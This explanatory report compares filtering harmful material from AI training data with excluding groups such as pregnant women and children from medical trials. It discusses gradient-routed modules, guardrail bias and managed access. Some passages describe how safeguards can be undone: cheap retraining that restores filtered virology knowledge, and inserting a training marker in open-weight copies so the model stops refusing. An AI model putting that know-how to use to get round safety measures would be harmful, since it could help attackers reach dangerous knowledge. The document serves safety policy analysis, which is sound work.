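Without the module, a gradient-routed model behaves much like a filtered model, so it probably has similar blind spots. But a developer can restore the missing knowledge for an approved user immediately, without retraining. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply dangerous documents in a prompt, as with filtered models.

In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words in a model with 700 million parameters. When they deleted the part that had learned those words, the model became much worse at predicting all kinds of text. A little more training repaired most of the general damage. After they also retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology papers and 0.03 higher on ordinary educational text. Later methods do much less general damage, but they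 have not been tried on a leading commercial model. Anthropic, which collaborated on the modules, has not used them in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. If making a vaccine and making a virus more dangerous depend on the same facts, those facts have to go in either the module or the shared part. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

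All three teams judged their language models by prediction error, so it is unknown how well the reduced versions recognize a removed subject or respond to questions about it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the method could help with recognition, because if virology knowledge is stored in a known part of the network, strong activity there would indicate that the model is using it. In principle, a company could have the full model check each request and the reduced one write the answer. This would roughly double the work of reading each request, and the company would have to keep the full model on its own computers.

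## How far does the comparison with medical trials hold?

The comparison holds best for text about particular groups of people, fairly well for toxic language, and only partly for viral sequences. It mostly fails for weapons-related knowledge, because the developer wants the model to lack that knowledge.

Nobody appears to have directly compared filtering AI training data for safety with excluding people from medical trials. Nagy, Sisk and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Will artificial intelligence widen the therapeutic gap between children and adults?*, where they warn that medical AI could repeat the history that made children "therapeutic orphans". Of the 1,426 AI trials they found on an American registry, 281 (20%) were open to children and 58 (4%) enrolled only children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* found that children accounted for just under 1% of the data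 in 181 public collections of medical images, and that models trained on adult chest X-rays gave more false positives in younger children.

The lack of children's X-rays in the training data did harm, much as a gap in trials does, but nobody had removed them to make a model safer. Nagy and colleagues blame the gap on low awareness, weak commercial incentives and a shortage of data. It is also simpler to fix than a gap left by filtering, because adding children's X-rays mainly puts privacy at risk, while restoring filtered text may bring back the danger that led to the filter.

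*Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) directly discusses filtering training data for language models in clinical uses such as therapy chatbots. It argues that removing toxic language from training prevents a model from identifying it, including in the model's own output. The experiments with toxicity filters support a weaker claim, since models trained on filtered data were usually only a little worse at recognizing toxic language.

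### What the two have in common

Excluding people from medical trials and leaving harmful material out of AI training data both protect someone but leave gaps in knowledge. *Do pregnant people have opportunities to participate in clinical trials?* describes how exclusion sometimes protects the individuals left out of a trial, but the missing evidence later leads doctors to withhold or withdraw safe and effective treatments from pregnant people more widely.

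In both medicine and AI, the excluded cases still occur in practice. Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello argue in *Should Pregnant People Be in Clinical Trials?* that excluding pregnant women from trials doesn't protect them, because they take medicines anyway and nobody learns from it. Similarly, a moderation tool receives abusive posts every day, whether or not its developer removed such posts from the training data.

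Drug companies and AI developers also have similar reasons to exclude too much. An injury during a trial is easy to trace to the people who ran it, but harm to a patient whose doctor had no evidence to go on is much harder to trace. A chatbot that writes a slur embarrasses its developer, while few people notice the abuse that a moderation tool misses.

Experts interviewed for *Lessons from PrEP* described a paradox in which researchers need evidence that a treatment is safe in pregnancy before they can justify the trials that would provide it. Medical researchers can't find out what a drug does in pregnancy without exposing some pregnancies to it. AI developers can train two small models, one with the harmful material and one without it, test both in private and then delete them. They therefore can't give the same excuse for not knowing what a model loses when they filter its training data.

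### Who lacks the knowledge, and who pays for it

When a medical trial excludes a group, nobody knows how the drug affects that group until researchers study it. Filtering leaves only the model without the knowledge, which still exists in the removed documents.

The developer may also lack tests of what the model has lost, and is then like a doctor prescribing without trial evidence. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic checked that their weapons filter had spared general chemistry and biology, but they did not check specialties such as the treatment of poisoning.

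Doctors can at least see from a drug label when evidence is missing. According to *Proposed roadmap for regulatory leadership*, about 89% of drug labels include no human data on pregnancy. When the filtered model gave bullying as the cause of botulism, nothing in its answer indicated that training data was missing. Unless the developer discloses the gap, users may learn of it only from the model's mistakes.

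The two kinds of exclusion also harm different people. When trials leave out pregnant women, the harm falls later on other pregnant women. When a developer leaves out abusive posts, it falls on users who get poor answers, moderators who have to catch what the tool misses, and the targets of the abuse, rather than on the people who wrote the posts. Text about particular groups is the exception. If a filter removes much of the writing in African American English, the people whose writing is missing are also the ones the model will serve worse.

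### Who is at risk from inclusion

Medical trials mainly endanger their participants, who can consent to the risk and are monitored by researchers. But harmful training data endangers third parties who never agreed to the risk, such as the targets of abuse a model writes or the victims of an attack it helps plan.

Pregnancy weakens this contrast. *The inclusion of pregnant women in research during disease outbreaks globally* reports that pregnant women are most often excluded to protect the fetus, which can't consent either. But the size of a trial limits how many pregnancies it puts at risk, and researchers can stop it early. Bilinski and colleagues estimate that a trial of thalidomide in 200 women would have harmed about 33 babies. An open-weight model has no such limit, because its developer can't recall the copies.

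### How long the gap lasts

Most evidence on drugs in pregnancy comes from reports and studies after approval, which typically take a decade or more to validate, according to *Proposed roadmap for regulatory leadership*. A developer can sometimes fill a gap in a model within a day. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, restoring the largest model's performance on viruses cost under $80. The paper estimates that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, although those runs did not fully restore the missing knowledge.

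A quick repair is welcome if the gap was an accident. But if the developer created the gap to keep a model from helping with weapons, a quick repair means the safeguard is weak. Medicine has no equivalent conflict, because the purpose of excluding pregnant women from trials is not to keep doctors from learning how to treat them.

### Four questions about each kind of material

Excluding people from medical trials led to injury when they received the treatment anyway and responded differently from those tested. The first two questions in the table apply these two conditions to training data. The other two compare the risks of including the harmful material with the risks of safer ways to gain the same knowledge.

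| Material | Does the model meet it in use? | Does it differ from what the developer kept? | Can the model gain the knowledge at lower risk? | Whom could including it harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Often, especially in moderation | In intent more than in vocabulary | Largely, by reading toxic text without learning to write it | People who receive abusive output |
| Weapons-related knowledge | Rarely, mostly from specialists and attackers | Yes, in its specific facts | Partly, through access for approved users | Potentially very many people |
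| Text about particular groups | Constantly | Often, in dialect, slang and viewpoint | Yes, since much of the removed text is harmless | Mostly nobody, but sometimes the group itself |
| Viral sequences | Often, if virus researchers use the model | Depends on the virus and the task | Partly, through controlled access | People exposed to a virus designed with the model's help |

Toxic language meets both conditions for damage. But Wang and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can get better at recognizing toxic text without learning to write it. Medical researchers have no such option, because a trial can't reveal a drug's effects on a pregnant woman without exposing her to them.

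A filter that removes weapons-related knowledge succeeds when the model can't help an attacker, so the comparison with medicine applies only to the legitimate work that suffers as a side effect. A vaccine researcher who gets poor answers is much like a heart-failure patient whose kidney function was too poor for the RALES trial. Each exclusion was made for a good reason, but someone it wasn't aimed at has to manage without the missing knowledge.

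Text about particular groups is the closest match to medicine. As in trials, the people harmed by leaving it out can also be the ones put at risk by including it. The two students who read flagged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues could explain what harm would come from keeping or removing each one. They marked 41 for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as sexual commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible. They also wanted to keep 76 for their practical information and 54 for their political viewpoints. Two readers are too few to establish what the groups themselves would want.

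For viral sequences, the effect of filtering depends on what researchers want to predict. In the two largest protein models, filtering hurt predictions of a virus's fitness (roughly, how well it functions and reproduces) more than predictions of whether its proteins stay stable. Stability probably depends on much the same chemistry in all proteins, so a model can learn about it from other organisms. Similarly, in pediatrics, researchers can often extrapolate from adults to judge whether a drug works, but they need new data on the dose.

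Including viruses in training data doesn't ensure that a model will work well on new ones. *ViroBench* tested 66 models of DNA and RNA on identifying viruses and their hosts. The models' performance fell sharply on groups of viruses missing from the examples used to teach the task, and on viruses discovered after those examples. A vaccine researcher facing a new outbreak would work with this kind of virus.

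Controlled access can also delay research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how proposed restrictions on pathogen data would have worked early in the pandemic. A few weeks spent checking a laboratory's credentials could matter a great deal at the start of an outbreak, even if the same delay may not matter in an ordinary year.

### Matching the repairs

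Most medical repairs have a rough counterpart in AI training, but only reweighting works in almost the same way in both fields.

| Medical repair | Nearest method in AI training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment rules for women and minorities | Keeping a minimum share of text about each group | Text about a group may not come from its members |
| Required or rewarded studies in children | Testing the model on the removed subject | Developers have no comparable reward for doing so |
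| Extrapolating doses from adults | Letting the model infer the missing facts from related ones | Doctors can check a dose against blood tests, but a user may have nothing to check an answer against |
| Admitting pregnant women in stages | Adding harmful material in a labeled or rewritten form | Stopping a trial ends the exposure, but a trained model keeps what it learned |
| Pregnancy registries | Recording a model's failures after release | Nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model |
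| Reweighting trial results | Reweighting the remaining training data | It hardly fails, and neither method can restore a kind of case that is completely missing |

#### Requiring studies

Nagy and colleagues propose extending the American laws on children's medicines to medical AI, including the requirement to study children and the reward for doing so. On their website, Bilinski and colleagues propose similar measures for drugs in pregnancy. They also propose public funding for drugs whose patents have expired, because a longer monopoly is no incentive for studying those drugs.

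The equivalent for filtering would be a rule requiring developers to test what a model lost and publish the results. This should be much cheaper than a drug trial, because the developer already has the removed documents and can write test questions from them. However, a developer could choose tests that its model was bound to pass, much as companies under the pediatric laws ran newborn studies of drugs that newborns rarely receive.

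#### Admitting material in stages

esanum's *Rethinking the inclusion of pregnant and breastfeeding individuals in clinical trials* describes the draft E21 guideline as part of a move from "default exclusion toward structured evaluation". Developers have little to base such an evaluation on. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says that there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and leave out viral data.

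*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a more controlled way to include dangerous material. A developer generates questions from hazardous biology texts and fine-tunes the model on two responses to each: the hazardous answer, always preceded by a special marker, and a refusal without the marker. The model never learns to write the marker, and the developer leaves it out when people use the model, so the model should refuse hazardous questions. It should still answer harmless questions on closely related subjects, because it did not learn to refuse those. Filtered models may struggle to tell the two kinds of question apart, as Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models struggled to distinguish two branches of medicine.

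This method allows exposure only under chosen conditions, like a trial that starts late in pregnancy. But the harmful knowledge stays in the model, as it does with other forms of labeling, and anyone who runs an open-weight copy could presumably insert the marker.

#### Watching for failures

A company that runs its own model can record the abuse the model misses and the harmless questions it refuses, much as a registry records birth defects. In both cases, some people are harmed before anyone can learn from the records.

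The tools for detecting the failures may share the filter's bias. Stranisci and colleagues tested guardrails, models that screen text while a chatbot is in use, on sentences that at least one training filter had flagged. Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, marked 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans as unsafe, compared with 26.2% of those mentioning people from other regions. C4's word list had flagged 99.3% of the same Central American sentences. A developer who relied on Llama Guard to find the word list's mistakes would miss most of them.

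#### Dividing access

Giving the full model only to approved users has no close counterpart among the fixes for medical trials. Regulators restrict who can obtain some drugs, but they don't hide trial results from most doctors. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes several levels of access, based on the tool's risk and whether the user has a legitimate purpose, and gives guidance on verifying users.

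Divided access makes sense when the knowledge itself is dangerous. It would make little sense for toxic language or text about particular groups, because almost every user needs a model that understands such text.
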